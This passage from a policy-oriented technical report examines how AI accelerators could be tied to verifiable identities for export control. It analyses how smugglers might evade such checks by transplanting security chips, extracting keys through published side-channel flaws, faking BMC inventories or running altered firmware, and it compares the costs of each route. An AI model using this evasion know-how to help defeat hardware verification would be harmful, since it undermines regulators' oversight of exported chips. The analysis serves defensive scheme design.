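2. It prevents the other processor from starting while it reads that processor's firmware from the flash and checks the manufacturer's signature.
3. If the signature is valid, it lets the other processor start.

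A TPM has no such control. It shares a simple data connection with the processor and waits for commands.

| | Secure element | TPM | External root of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Stores keys and signs with them | Also records what software a computer has loaded | Checks another chip's firmware before it runs |
| Source of the information it signs | The device that uses it | The computer's own software | The flash memory, which it reads itself |
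| What a valid signature proves directly | This secure element answered | This TPM answered | This security chip answered and reported certain firmware |

### What the certificates vouch for

A TPM's permanent identity is its endorsement key. The TPM's maker certifies this key, usually before the chip reaches the factory that solders it to a board, so the certificate can't identify the computer the TPM ended up in.

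The endorsement key normally doesn't sign anything, because anyone who saw two of its signatures could tell that they came from the same computer. The TPM signs with a separate attestation key instead and shows that the two keys belong together:

1. The verifier chooses a random value and encrypts it with the public half of the endorsement key, together with a fingerprint of the attestation key.
2. The TPM decrypts the message and releases the value only if it also holds the attestation key with that fingerprint.
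3. The verifier receives the correct value and concludes that both keys are in the same TPM.

This is good evidence about the TPM, but no step involves the GPU or even the motherboard. Nvidia installs the attestation key in its switch trays in advance and certifies it, which further shows only that Nvidia once had this TPM.

External roots of trust have the same limitation. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists five in one GB200 switch tray: one for the BMC, one for a programmable chip, one for the main processor's start-up firmware and one for each of two switch chips. Each reports digests of its own firmware and of the firmware it protects. According to NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements*, the two switch chips share one set of reference values because they normally run the same firmware. The digests identify only a firmware version, so a root of trust moved to another tray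 with the same version would report the same digests.

These chips' responses are also hard to time, because a verifier outside the tray can't challenge the chips directly. It sends its request to the BMC or to the tray's operating system. The BMC starts a task to collect the signed answer, and the verifier has to keep checking whether the task has finished. This adds an irregular delay to the signing time, so a regulator must either accept a looser bound on distance or repeat the check many times. The landmark server would also have to supply its own random number, because the owner controls the BMC, and NVIDIA lets the BMC generate the number if the verifier omits it.

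### Why tamper resistance does not prevent a transplant

Common Criteria is the strictest widely used scheme for rating how well security chips resist attack. An accredited laboratory attacks the chip and grades its resistance from 1 to 5. Roche reports that Infineon, one of the largest makers of secure elements, has its TPMs tested at level 4 and its other security chips at level 5.

Tamper resistance keeps a key secret, so a higher rating makes the key harder to clone, but it doesn't make the chip harder to transplant. A smuggler can move the whole chip to a decoy without knowing the key, and the chip will go on signing there as it did beside the GPU. A tracking key in a level 5 chip is therefore not necessarily safer than one in a GPU.

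The effect on cost is easy to see. Let *e* be the cost per accelerator of extracting the key and *t* the cost of moving the chip. If the GPU works without the chip and the time limit rules out a relay, the smuggler pays

min(*e*, *t*).

Suppose extracting the key costs $5,000, and transplanting the security chip takes a technician two hours at $100 an hour. A smuggler who transplants the chip pays $200, even if the manufacturer switches to a better chip that raises the cost of extraction to $50,000.

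Many secure elements have sensors for light, voltage and other signs of an attack on the chip itself, but these wouldn't necessarily make the chip erase its key when someone removes it from the board. Removal cuts the chip's power, but so does switching off the server, so the chip can't treat power loss as an attack. A battery-powered enclosure around the whole module could detect removal, but that would be a different product, with the risk of false alarms discussed earlier. The heat of removal might not destroy the chip either, because the chip has already survived being soldered to the board at the factory.

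The published work on moving security chips comes mostly from research on disk encryption. Many computers store the disk's key in a TPM, which releases the key only if the recorded software matches the expected software. *TPM is not the holy way* (Forgette, 2022) explores moving a computer's TPM and hard disk to another maker's motherboard, so that the same attack would work whatever the original computer was. *TPM sniffing* also warns that an attacker could take the TPM off the board and give it the expected records directly. On many server motherboards, the TPM is a plug-in module that can be removed without unsoldering.

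Removing a soldered chip takes workshop skill, and some chips will not survive. Destroying a $5 security chip matters less to a smuggler than destroying a GPU. The smuggler loses a decoy for one accelerator but can still send the intact accelerator abroad. The registry would receive no answer from the destroyed chip, but the owner might be able to explain this as an ordinary hardware failure if it happened rarely.

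### The host supplies a TPM's measurements

An obvious objection is that a TPM signs a description of its computer, so a TPM in a decoy should give itself away. The description consists of digests, which the TPM combines in special registers. Each time the computer loads a program, it sends the program's digest *m* to the TPM, which replaces the register's value *R* with

*R*′ = *H*(*R* ‖ *m*),

where *H* is a digest function and ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. Software can't simply write a chosen value into the register. To reach a particular value, it has to send the right digests in the right order, starting from zero.

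But the TPM cannot check where the digests came from. If a decoy sends the digests of the original server's software, the TPM records the same register values and signs them. The protection depends on the first program the computer runs, which must report the next program accurately before anything else can interfere, but in a tracking scheme the owner chooses the computer that houses the TPM.

Even on the original computer, the registers can be unreliable. They are supposed to return to zero only when the whole computer restarts. *TPM GPIO fail* (2024) demonstrates a software attack that exploits faulty firmware from the computer's maker and lets an operating system set the registers to arbitrary values on some computers with a separate TPM. The same researchers had earlier achieved a similar result by resetting the TPM alone while the computer kept running.

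An external root of trust is better on this point because it reads the flash itself instead of relying on the processor's report of what it loaded. *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, a post in Nvidia's forum, describes the external root of trust as the owner of the board's flash. But the flash is also a separate chip, and its firmware is the same on every unit of the model. A correct digest therefore shows that the security chip has access to genuine firmware, but not that it is connected to a GPU.

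### Platform certificates

Computer makers can use a platform certificate, a Trusted Computing Group standard format, to record which TPM belongs to which machine. The maker signs the certificate, which names the TPM's endorsement certificate and the computer's model and serial number. It can also list components, so a server maker could include the serial numbers of the eight GPU modules. When someone replaces a part, the maker or another trusted party can issue an additional certificate that records the change.

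This fills a gap, because the TPM maker's own certificate can't identify the board. For export control, a registry could use it to record which TPM belongs in which server. A response from a different TPM would then show that something was wrong.

A transplant doesn't cause that mismatch, though. The smuggler leaves the right TPM behind, and it answers with the right key. The mismatch is between the list and the hardware around the TPM, and someone has to look at that hardware to find it. There are three ways to do so:

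- Software on the server can read the serial numbers of its components and compare them with the list. The owner controls this software and can make it report whatever the certificate says.
- An inspector can compare the list with the labels. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly moved the labels with a hair dryer.
- The verifier can ask each GPU on the list to sign a challenge with its own key.

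Only the last of these gives strong evidence that the right GPU is present, and it makes the TPM almost unnecessary for tracking. A platform certificate is more useful to an honest buyer checking whether someone swapped a part during delivery, because that buyer has good reason to run the comparison properly.

### Can an Nvidia GPU start without its external root of trust?

A better reason to think a transplant would fail is that the GPU might stop working. If the H100 needs the CEC1736 to start, leaving that chip in Johor would make the rest of the module useless in China. This dependence could make an external root of trust a reasonable place for a key, but it would not protect a TPM-based scheme, because a GPU module doesn't depend on the motherboard's TPM.

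Nvidia does not appear to have published an answer. The available documents point in different directions:

| Evidence | Does it suggest that the GPU needs the part? |
|---|---|
| The external root of trust starts before the GPU's own security processor and checks that processor's firmware | Yes, on modules that have the part |
| Descriptions of the H100's start-up list the part only "if present" | No, because some versions apparently lack it |
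| The GPU's own security processor starts from unchangeable code on the die and checks the same firmware again | No, at least for the check itself |

The Linux kernel document *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, which covers Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, supports the last row. It says the die's security processor starts running as soon as the GPU receives power, and it does not mention an external part. This is weak evidence because the document is for driver programmers, who don't need to know what happens before the driver loads.

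Two other Nvidia products show why it would be wrong to guess whether a board would work with its external root of trust removed. IGX is a line of industrial computers whose BMC has an external root of trust in the production version but not in the developer kit. The same kind of BMC can therefore work without the part. But the developer kit was designed that way, so it doesn't show that a production unit would work after losing the part. The two versions also need different update procedures, and Nvidia's *Update Your BMC Firmware* warns that using the wrong one leaves the BMC beyond recovery. In the GB200, the external root of trust seems to help the main processor start. Nvidia's *Known Issues* describes the two falling back to a second copy of the firmware when the first fails.

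The H100's die most likely does not need an external root of trust, but a module built around one might not start if that chip were removed. A regulator could settle the question by having a laboratory test a few modules, and should do so before relying on this interpretation.

Even a module that fails the test may need only a working security chip, not necessarily its original one. Microchip's *Soteria-G1* (2019) includes a diagram of an earlier Microchip chip, the CEC1702, connected to another processor. The essential connections are the flash and a reset line, and a channel for exchanging messages is optional. The reset line only controls whether the processor can run and carries no proof of which chip is sending the signal, so a processor connected this way couldn't distinguish its original security chip from a replacement. The newer part on Nvidia's modules may work differently. Tracking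 would depend on whether the die checks the part's identity cryptographically, and nothing public indicates that the H100 does.

### Interception between a TPM and its processor

A separate chip also has to communicate over wires on the circuit board, and an owner can read the signals on them. Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM* describes capturing the key for BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, this way. In BitLocker's default setting, the TPM releases the disk's key automatically at start-up, and the key crosses the board unencrypted. Tom's Hardware's *BitLocker key sniffing is still possible on modern Windows 11 laptops* reports that the method still works on recent machines with a separate TPM.

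This doesn't reveal the TPM's identity key. The disk key has to leave the TPM because the processor needs it to decrypt the disk, but a signing key stays inside and only the signatures come out. Someone who records the connection for a year will collect many signatures but won't be able to produce a new one, unless the signing process leaks information in some other way.

The results do rule out one simple way of tying a GPU to its security chip, in which the security chip sends the GPU a secret at each start-up and the GPU will not run without it. If the secret crossed the board unencrypted, an owner could record it once, leave the security chip in Johor and supply the recording to the GPU in China.

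The current TPM standard supports encrypting the connection between the processor and the TPM, but Bureau Veritas' *TPM Sniffing Attacks Against Non-Bitlocker Targets* finds that disk-encryption products rarely use this feature. Encryption also raises a circular problem, which Bureau Veritas credits to the researcher Trammell Hudson. The processor needs a secret or a trusted record of its own to be sure that it is setting up encryption with the right TPM, but a processor that could store one safely would have less need of a TPM. An accelerator with a fused key on its die is better placed because it already has somewhere to keep such a secret.

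### Extracting keys from certified chips

If a manufacturer tied the GPU firmly to its security chip, tamper resistance would matter, because a smuggler who could no longer leave the security chip behind could instead copy its key and send the complete, working module to China. Certified chips have a good but far from perfect record of resisting tampering.

In 2010, the hardware engineer Christopher Tarnovsky told a security conference that he had opened an Infineon chip of a type used in TPMs and tapped its internal wiring to read protected data. The attack took painstaking laboratory work. Later attacks have relied more on side channels, which are much easier to repeat.

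The attack in TPM-Fail (Moghimi et al., 2019) relied on measuring signing times and needed no contact with the chip's circuits. Before firmware updates fixed the flaw, an owner could have carried out the attack on a running server without opening the machine.

In 2021, the French security company NinjaLab attacked the Google Titan Security Key, a login token unrelated to the Titan chip in Google's servers. The token contained a secure element from NXP's older P5x family. According to Roche of NinjaLab, an attacker needed the token for about 10 hours to measure the chip while it signed, then about 6 hours for calculation. NXP was already replacing the P5x with newer families.

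Roche's own attack, EUCLEAK, is more serious for tracking because it is faster and affects more products. It targets Infineon's implementation of ECDSA, the signature scheme described in the previous section. In ECDSA, the chip divides by a secret random number *k*, and on Infineon's chips the time this took depended on *k*. A few minutes of electromagnetic measurements were enough to recover the private key.

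Roche first studied the leak on a cheap smart card with a similar chip, where he could choose the key, and then extracted a key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a popular login token. He also found the weakness in Infineon's newer chips, including its TPMs. The project took two years. The calculation after the measurements took about 24 hours, and Roche thought more engineering could reduce that to under an hour.

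The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. Roche also used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but was confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. If the €10,000 setup were used on a thousand chips, it would cost €10 per chip.

The weakness had been in Infineon's products for more than 14 years and had gone undetected through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at levels 4 and 5. The evaluations still had some value, since a specialist needed two years to find the flaw. But a regulator can't treat a certificate as proof that extraction is impossible, and one undiscovered flaw in a shared software library can affect every product that uses it.

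Infineon learned of the problem in April 2024 and confirmed in July that it had developed and tested a patch. Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey, had switched to a different cryptographic library in May, and Roche confirmed that the new tokens resist the attack. That largely solves the problem for people buying new login tokens. The problem is harder to fix when the key is used to track accelerators, because the owner decides when to install an update and could copy the key first. The update would stop the leak but leave the identity key unchanged, so the copy would work until someone replaced or revoked the certificate.

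*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes work that the consultancy NCC Group began in late 2024 after a request to reproduce EUCLEAK. A smuggler exploiting a published weakness might therefore not need to repeat the original two years of research.

Cloning can be cheaper than a transplant when there are many accelerators. Suppose that developing an extraction method costs $500,000 and each chip then takes half an hour of a technician's time, or $50. Cloning 1,000 accelerators would cost $550 each, well above the $200 for a transplant in the earlier example, but cloning 10,000 would cost $100 each. These figures are also invented, and the development cost would be much lower for someone who could start from published research.

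None of these studies attacked the CEC1736, so they provide no direct evidence of how well Nvidia's external root of trust protects its key. A leak in Infineon's software doesn't imply one in another company's chip, even though the external roots of trust in the GB200 switch tray also sign with ECDSA.

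## Identity held by management controllers and board memory

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is the small computer that administers a server. Unlike a security chip, which does little besides store a key and sign with it, the BMC runs a full operating system, accepts new firmware and is designed to let the owner control the machine remotely. It may still look like a convenient place for a tracking identity, because AI servers already have a BMC and it already keeps a list of their parts.

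### A second computer inside the server

In the Black Hat security conference talk *Lights Out*, Moore (2026) describes the baseboard management controller (BMC) as a separate machine with its own processor, memory, user accounts and copy of Linux. It runs on standby power, so it starts before the server's main processors and keeps running after they shut down. Administrators use it to switch the server on and off, operate its screen and keyboard remotely, and replace the server's firmware. NVIDIA's DGX H100 servers rely on a BMC, according to the company's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*.

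The always-on operation of a baseboard management controller (BMC) is of limited use for tracking GPUs, because the BMC can respond while the GPUs have no power or after someone has removed them.

The BMC identifies the server's contents partly by querying parts on an internal management bus, such as network cards, power supplies and GPUs. Each part replies with a description of itself. Moore points out that this path has no authentication, so the BMC accepts the description from any part connected to the bus. He worries about a counterfeit or second-hand part that attacks the BMC. A smuggler could use the same gap more simply, by connecting a cheap device that replies with an expensive GPU's model and serial number.

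Some newer parts can also sign a statement about themselves, which the BMC passes on. The BMC shares its inventory over the network through Redfish, a web-based standard for managing servers, or through an older protocol, IPMI.

### Serial numbers in rewritable memory

The rest of the inventory comes from small memory chips on the boards. The factory writes the maker, model and serial number into them, and they keep this data without power. They are usually rewritable, because factories and repair shops need to correct the data or transfer it to a replacement board.

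The fourth generation of iLO, HPE's BMC, has such a record. According to Moore, the record's 128 bytes contain a serial number, the factory password, a licence key and a checksum. A checksum is a short number computed from the other data to reveal accidental damage. Computing it requires no secret, so anyone who changes the serial number can compute a matching checksum.

Changing identity data may require little authority. Moore found that iLO 4 and iLO 5 list commands for permanently altering a memory module's identity under "User", the lowest level an ordinary account can have. He cautions that he recorded what the firmware lists, which may differ from what each device enforces.

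A manufacturer could sign the record, which would stop a smuggler from inventing a serial number. It would not stop copying. If *r* is the record of a genuine GPU module and *σ* the manufacturer's signature on it, anyone who can read the memory can write both *r* and *σ* into a decoy, and

Verify(*p*, *r*, *σ*) = yes

in both places. Only a private key that the memory does not reveal can distinguish the original from the copy.

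Serial numbers aren't secret either. Many BMCs give a 16-byte identifier to anyone who asks for it, without requiring a login. Moore shows that Dell's identifier contains the server's service tag, HPE's contains a serial number, and Supermicro's contains the address of a network port. In his scan of the public internet, 33,440 devices returned this identifier.

Rewritable memory therefore has the same weakness as the labels that the Super Micro defendants allegedly moved. It still lets an honest owner keep accurate records and a registry operator notice when the same serial number appears at two sites. It might also expose a careless smuggler who changes the sticker but not the memory, though anyone preparing a decoy for an inspection would soon learn to change both.

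### Where a BMC keeps its keys

A BMC needs several secret keys of its own. One proves its identity to a browser that connects to it, another may identify it to other machines, and others encrypt the passwords it stores. Moore compared where three manufacturers keep the last kind:

| BMC firmware | Where the key is | What one stolen key opens |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | In the firmware, the same for every unit | The stored passwords of every BMC that uses this firmware |
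| OpenBMC (open source) | In a file next to the passwords | The passwords on one unit |
| Lenovo XCC | In a secure element on the board | The passwords on one board |

A tracking key could be stored in any of the places that hold these keys, though these are not attestation keys. The Supermicro arrangement would be useless for tracking, because the key is in firmware that customers can download, and a key shared by every unit can't identify the one that is answering. The OpenBMC arrangement gives each unit its own key, but any software that controls the BMC can read it. With the Lenovo arrangement, that software could at most obtain signatures from the secure element, if the element is as resistant as its maker intends.

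Shared keys are common. Moore's scan found 13,669 devices using a private key that their makers had published inside firmware. Nvidia's DGX-1, DGX-2 and DGX A100 servers also had a hard-coded RSA key in their BMC firmware, a flaw rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity, according to *CVE-2020-11487* (2020), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

### Holder, reporter and carrier

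In a tracking scheme, a BMC can hold the identity key itself, report the identities of other components, or relay an answer that a GPU has signed. Let *m* be the landmark server's random challenge, *L* a list of the GPUs in the server, and *D* a GPU's description of itself. As before, ‖ joins two values end to end.

| Role | What the landmark server receives | What an owner who controls the BMC can do |
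|---|---|---|
| Holder | Sign(*s*_BMC, *m*) | Answer after removing the GPUs, or copy the key and answer from another computer |
| Reporter | *L*, perhaps as Sign(*s*_BMC, *m* ‖ *L*) | Put any serial numbers in *L* |
| Carrier | Sign(*s*_GPU, *m* ‖ *D*) | Delay, withhold or redirect the answer, but not forge it |

The BMC usually sits on the motherboard, while the GPUs are on removable modules. If the BMC holds the key, the easiest evasion requires no attack: the owner can unplug the modules, send them to China and leave the rest of the server in Johor, where the BMC will keep signing. A secure element on the motherboard wouldn't help, because it would stay behind too. If software can read the key, the owner can also copy it, send the complete server abroad and answer from any computer. That computer can impersonate any server whose key the owner has copied, or any server in a product line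 that shares one key.

The BMC can sign the list it reports, which makes the report look stronger than it is. The signature shows only which BMC produced the list, and it is valid whatever the list contains. An owner can therefore have the BMC report eight H100s that were removed months ago. An unsigned list is even weaker evidence, since any computer at the site could send it.

A regulator who compares the BMC's inventory with one from software on the main processors could still miss a false list, because the two are not independent. NVIDIA describes how its researchers used control of a BMC to get into the server's main operating system without a password for it. They also changed the settings that decide which software the server may start. Control can also pass from the main processors to the BMC.

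A BMC that relays the GPU's signed answer can't alter or replace it without the GPU's private key, but the BMC can still cause problems in three ways.

- It can withhold the answer, which looks like an ordinary network failure.
- It can delay the answer, which only makes the GPU look farther away. That hurts the owner and could matter if an intruder wanted to make an honest company appear non-compliant.
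- It can redirect the challenge to the registered GPU abroad. This is the relay described earlier, and the time limit has to stop it.

As with the switch trays in the previous section, collecting an answer through a BMC adds an irregular delay. If that delay varied by 200 milliseconds (an invented figure), a time limit that honest owners could nearly always meet would also give a signal time to travel 20,000 kilometres each way, halfway around the world. If the landmark server instead repeats the challenge until a fast answer arrives, it must not subtract the BMC's normal delay from the measured time, because an owner could write BMC firmware that collects answers faster.

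### Known compromises

The table lists the main cases, with severity scored from 0 to 10. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

| Case | Affected products | Access needed | Severity | Known exploitation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-6260 (2019) | BMCs with ASPEED's AST2400 or AST2500 chip | Usually root rights on the server | 9.8 | Absent from CISA's catalogue in August 2026 | Separate changes for each type of server |
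| iLOBleed (2021) | HPE iLO 4 | Through an earlier iLO flaw | No score, because it is malware | Attacks on Iranian organisations | Patch from 2017, though its sufficiency is disputed |
| CVE-2024-54085 (2025) | AMI MegaRAC SPx 12 and 13 | A connection to the BMC, without a password | 10.0 | In CISA's catalogue since June 2025 | Versions 12.7 and 13.5 |
| CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198 (2025) | Supermicro | BMC administrator | 6.6 and 6.4 | None recorded for the first in September 2025 | Researchers bypassed both fixes |
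| CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007 (2026) | Supermicro | BMC administrator | 7.2 each | None recorded for the first in January 2026 | New firmware in January 2026 |

Jeffery, Herrenschmidt and colleagues (2019), who discovered CVE-2019-6260, explain in *CVE-2019-6260* that ASPEED's chips give the server's main processor a direct path into the BMC's memory. ASPEED deliberately built these paths so that developers could recover a broken BMC and the main processor could drive the hardware when the BMC had no firmware. But software with root rights, meaning full control of the server's operating system, could also use them to copy or replace the BMC's firmware without a BMC password. The problem affected firmware from AMI, Supermicro and OpenBMC. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-6260* (2019) rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10.

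Repair was slow because some servers depend on the same paths. OpenBMC left each server's maintainers to disable the paths, and Supermicro promised further details in *Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Security Vulnerabilities* as ASPEED worked on fixes. Moore says affected parts continued to ship for years. OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-6260* (2019) doesn't list the flaw as exploited. The flaw matters for tracking because an owner could read a key in the BMC's flash with a program running on the server itself.

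iLOBleed is the best example of a BMC giving false reports. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* reports that the Tehran security company Amnpardaz found this malware in the firmware of HPE's BMCs, where attackers had used it to wipe the servers of Iranian organisations. It blocked firmware updates and reported that they had succeeded. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, describes what gave it away. An infected BMC claimed to run version 2.55 but still showed the login page of version 2.30. A more careful author could have copied the new page as well.

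HPE (2022) responded that it had fixed the underlying flaw in 2017 and that only iLO 4 was affected. In HPE's forum thread *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit*, someone from Amnpardaz replied that the attacks had also reached fully patched servers, including some from other generations. The persistent malware itself had turned up only in iLO 4.

A flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, the BMC firmware that many server makers use, let an outsider bypass the login. The Hacker News (2025) reported it in March 2025 with the maximum severity score of 10.0. Daily Security Review's *Critical MegaRAC Bug Lets Attackers Hijack and Brick Servers* says Eclypsium found it while studying the fix for a similar flaw from 2023, and lists the HPE Cray XD670 among the servers confirmed as vulnerable. CISA (2025) added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue on 25 June 2025, based on evidence of active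 exploitation. It was the first BMC flaw listed there, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

Nvidia's security team had already found 18 flaws in AMI's firmware and built nine working exploits for them. It presented the work in August 2023. According to DEF CON's *Breaking BMC* (2023), the work began with an analysis of Nvidia hardware. The team worked from a copy of the firmware, without source code. It found encrypted passwords stored beside their keys and noted that several standard protections against memory errors were missing. AMI patched the flaws.

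In 2026, Moore reported 123 confirmed flaws in BMCs and similar devices, including 9 critical and 14 high-severity ones. Most require a valid login, but four combinations of flaws, on three manufacturers' products, give an outsider administrator rights without a password. By his count, including his findings raises the share of internet-facing devices that anyone could take over without a password from 2.0% to 22.9%. Moore runs runZero, which sells software for finding such devices, so he has an interest in alarming results. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* names OpenBMC, AMI, Supermicro, HPE and Dell among the affected products but withholds details until the disclosure process ends, so the numbers are hard to check for now.

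### Why an owner needs none of these flaws

Most of this research concerns outsiders who want the access an owner already has. The AMI flaw scored 10.0 because it bypasses a login, but the owner knows the password. CVE-2019-6260 requires root rights on the server, which the owner also has. According to Moore, OpenBMC by design runs commands from root software on the server with administrator rights.

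If the BMC accepts any firmware, the owner can install a version that reports whatever the owner wants. OpenBMC's source code is public, so the change could be small. Forbidding custom firmware would be awkward for a regulator, because the largest cloud companies also run OpenBMC and may have good reasons to adapt it.

The severity scores therefore rank these flaws in nearly the reverse order of their importance for tracking. The Supermicro flaws scored only 6.4 to 7.2, presumably in part because an attacker must already be an administrator. But a smuggler would want these flaws because they defeat the check that stops an administrator from installing altered firmware.

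### What signed firmware changes

A manufacturer can make the BMC accept only firmware the manufacturer has signed. An owner who wants false reports must then exploit a flaw in the signature check, obtain the manufacturer's private key, or deceive the genuine firmware.

Supermicro's experience shows that such a check can be hard to get right. Ivanov (2025) explains in *Broken Trust* that the BMC used a table inside the new firmware file to decide which parts of the file the signature should cover. An attacker could alter this table so that the original signature still passed while the BMC installed different code. Nvidia's researchers found the first version of this flaw, which Supermicro patched in January 2025. Ivanov's team at the security company Binarly then bypassed the patch and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. The Hacker News (2025) reports severity scores of 6.6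 for the bypass and 6.4 for the similar flaw.

Supermicro fixed both, but Ivanov (2026) describes in *Have you patched?* how his team bypassed the fixes again. Supermicro released the next patches in January 2026, and he considers them effective on the two motherboards he examined, the X12STW-F and X13SEM-F. The process took three rounds and more than a year. He is still concerned that Supermicro did not replace its signing keys, and that the new checks on the X13SEM-F run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where someone with root access might bypass them. He reports no test on an AI server.

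A patch also protects a tracking scheme only if the owner installs it. A company can keep the flawed firmware and make the BMC report the new version, as the iLOBleed rootkit did, so the regulator needs evidence of the version from a source other than the BMC.

An external root of trust can sign a digest of the BMC's firmware, so the regulator can refuse answers from servers with old or altered firmware. The protection depends on how much of the firmware the check covers. The X13SEM-F has a root-of-trust feature for its BMC, but Ivanov found that it checked only the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, so his altered operating system still ran.

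Even a complete check of the BMC's firmware can't guarantee a correct inventory, and better engineering of the BMC can't change this. Genuine firmware will report a false serial number if the board memory contains one or a device on the management bus supplies one. The root of trust would still sign a correct digest, because the BMC would be running exactly the code its maker intended. A reliable inventory would require each GPU to sign its own identity, with the BMC only passing the signature along.

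An external root of trust could also hold the BMC's identity key, which would stop software from copying it. The owner would then have to extract the key from the security chip, move that chip, or remove the GPUs from the server. The first two options have the drawbacks described earlier.

### Copying files and moving parts

A key that software can read is easy to steal from a whole fleet. Data centres tend to standardise on one hardware configuration, so thousands of machines may share the same weakness, as Eclypsium points out. A program that copies the key from one BMC will probably work on the others.

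The costs can be compared with the earlier formula, *F*/*N* + *c*, which adds each accelerator's share of the development cost to the cost of treating it. Suppose, using invented figures, that finding a key shared by all units costs $20,000, with no further cost per accelerator. Copying a separate key from each BMC costs $50,000 to develop, plus $2 per accelerator for computer time and checking. Transplanting a security chip has no development cost but takes $200 of labour per accelerator, as in the previous section.

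| Cost per accelerator | 100 accelerators | 1,000 accelerators | 10,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key in the firmware | $200 | $20 | $2 |
| Separate key in each BMC's flash | $502 | $52 | $7 |
| Transplanted security chip | $200 | $200 | $200 |

For 100 accelerators, moving the chips costs no more than copying a separate key from each BMC, but for 10,000 it costs almost 30 times as much. At two hours per chip, moving 10,000 chips would keep ten technicians busy for a year. A program that needed one minute per key would copy all the keys unattended in a week.

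Removing only the GPUs and leaving the servers in place avoids both kinds of work, but the GPUs then need new servers abroad. If a server without its eight GPUs costs $40,000, replacing it adds $5,000 per GPU. A smuggler who can copy the BMC's key saves this money by shipping the complete servers and leaving behind one ordinary computer that answers identity checks for all of them.

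## Packages with several dies: which one holds the identity

A key inside the computing die avoids the weaknesses of separate security chips, BMCs and board memory. The H100 has one computing die, but many other accelerators have several dies in one package, some of which do no AI computing. If a non-computing die holds the key, an owner might be able to leave that die at the declared site and run the computing dies elsewhere.

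### Why chip makers divide a processor into several dies

Some packages contain several dies partly because the equipment that prints circuits on silicon can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time. The H100's die, at 814 square millimetres, is already close to that limit. A company that wants a larger processor has to join several dies.

Smaller dies also waste less silicon. If defects are scattered at random with an average of *D* per square centimetre, the share of dies of area *A* without a defect is

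*Y* = *e*^(−*DA*).

If a production line left 0.1 defects per square centimetre (an invented figure), 45% of dies measuring 8 square centimetres would be free of defects, compared with 90% of dies measuring 1 square centimetre. Testing the small dies before assembly saves money, because a defect then wastes one small die instead of the whole processor. Without testing, the chance that all eight small dies in a processor are good would again be 45%. In a white paper on its fifth-generation EPYC server processors, AMD (2025) gives this saving as a reason for using several dies. AMD also makes the dies with processor cores on newer production lines than the input/output (I/O) die. The I/O die connects the cores to memory and the rest of the server, and it needs larger circuits to drive the signals between them.

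AMD's MI300X accelerator combines the following parts:

- Eight computing dies do the AI arithmetic.
- Four I/O dies lie underneath them, each carrying two computing dies.
- Eight stacks of memory dies stand beside the I/O dies.
- An interposer, a thin slab of silicon with wiring in it, lies under the I/O dies and the memory and connects them.

The dies are joined in different ways, which matters to a smuggler trying to separate them. Slides from AMD (2024) on the MI300A, a version that also contains CPU dies, show that the memory is attached with microbumps (tiny solder joints). The computing dies are attached by hybrid bonding, which fuses copper contacts on the two dies without solder. The interposer is passive (it contains only wiring), so it can't hold a key.

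### Where AMD and Nvidia put the key

Engineers still describe keys and security processors as "on-die", but in a package with several dies, the term doesn't specify which one. For example, coreboot's *AMD Platform Security Processor (PSP) Firmware Integration Guide* describes AMD's security processor as "on-die", which doesn't indicate what else is on that die. The table separates the published facts from what seems likely.

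| Product | Published facts | Likely place of the key | Computing dies that must stay with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation EPYC | Each die combines cores with I/O | A die with cores | At least one |
| Fifth-generation EPYC | The security processor is on the I/O die | The I/O die | None |
| AMD MI200 | Two identical dies, each with computing, memory and communication circuits | One or both dies | At least one of two |
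| AMD MI300X | Eight computing dies on four I/O dies | An I/O die | None, if the owner can break the bonds |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Two joined dies and a fused key | One or both dies | At least one of two |

AMD's server processors are the clearest case. AMD says the security processor is on the I/O die, close to the memory controllers that encrypt the server's memory. Up to 16 dies with processor cores connect to that I/O die. AMD has put cores and I/O on separate dies since the second generation. In the first, each die combined cores with I/O and memory controllers, according to IT Pro's *A deep-dive into AMD's Zen 2 architecture and next-gen EPYC chips*. The security processor therefore almost certainly shared a die with cores and moved when AMD split them, but AMD's white paper confirms its location only for the fifth generation.

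Moving the key to a die without cores didn't prevent cloning, since Buhren and Krachenfels extracted keys from processors made before and after the change. It does affect transplanting, because an owner who left the key behind in the first generation also had to leave some cores, while the die that holds the key in the fifth generation has none.

For the MI300X, the evidence is weaker. *AMD Instinct MI300X Generative AI Accelerator and Platform Architecture* (Smith and Alla, 2024) lists attestation among the security features of a board with eight accelerators. The board uses SPDM, a standard protocol for requesting certificates and signed measurements from a device. Smith and Alla don't say whether an accelerator or another chip on the board signs the response or, if an accelerator does, which of its dies signs it.

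The identity key is most likely in the I/O dies. AMD says they contain the "system infrastructure", and its server processors set a precedent for keeping the key there. But if all four I/O dies have the same design, each may have its own security processor and fuses, and a regulator would need to know which one identifies the package.

It is also unclear which die holds the identity in AMD's newer accelerators. The MI350 has eight computing dies on two I/O dies, according to AMD's white paper on the series. For the MI455X, AMD describes a root of trust on the "GPU SOC", which could mean any die in a package with eight computing dies and two "fabric and cache" dies.

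Nvidia describes its Blackwell data-centre GPU as two dies, each about as large as the printing equipment allows, joined by a fast link so that they work as one GPU. Its white paper on confidential computing places the root of trust on the GPU die, which is exact for the H100 but ambiguous for Blackwell because it has two. Gu and colleagues found signs in Nvidia's driver that, from Blackwell onwards, the SEC2 processor can also start the GPU System Processor, but this doesn't show which die either processor is on.

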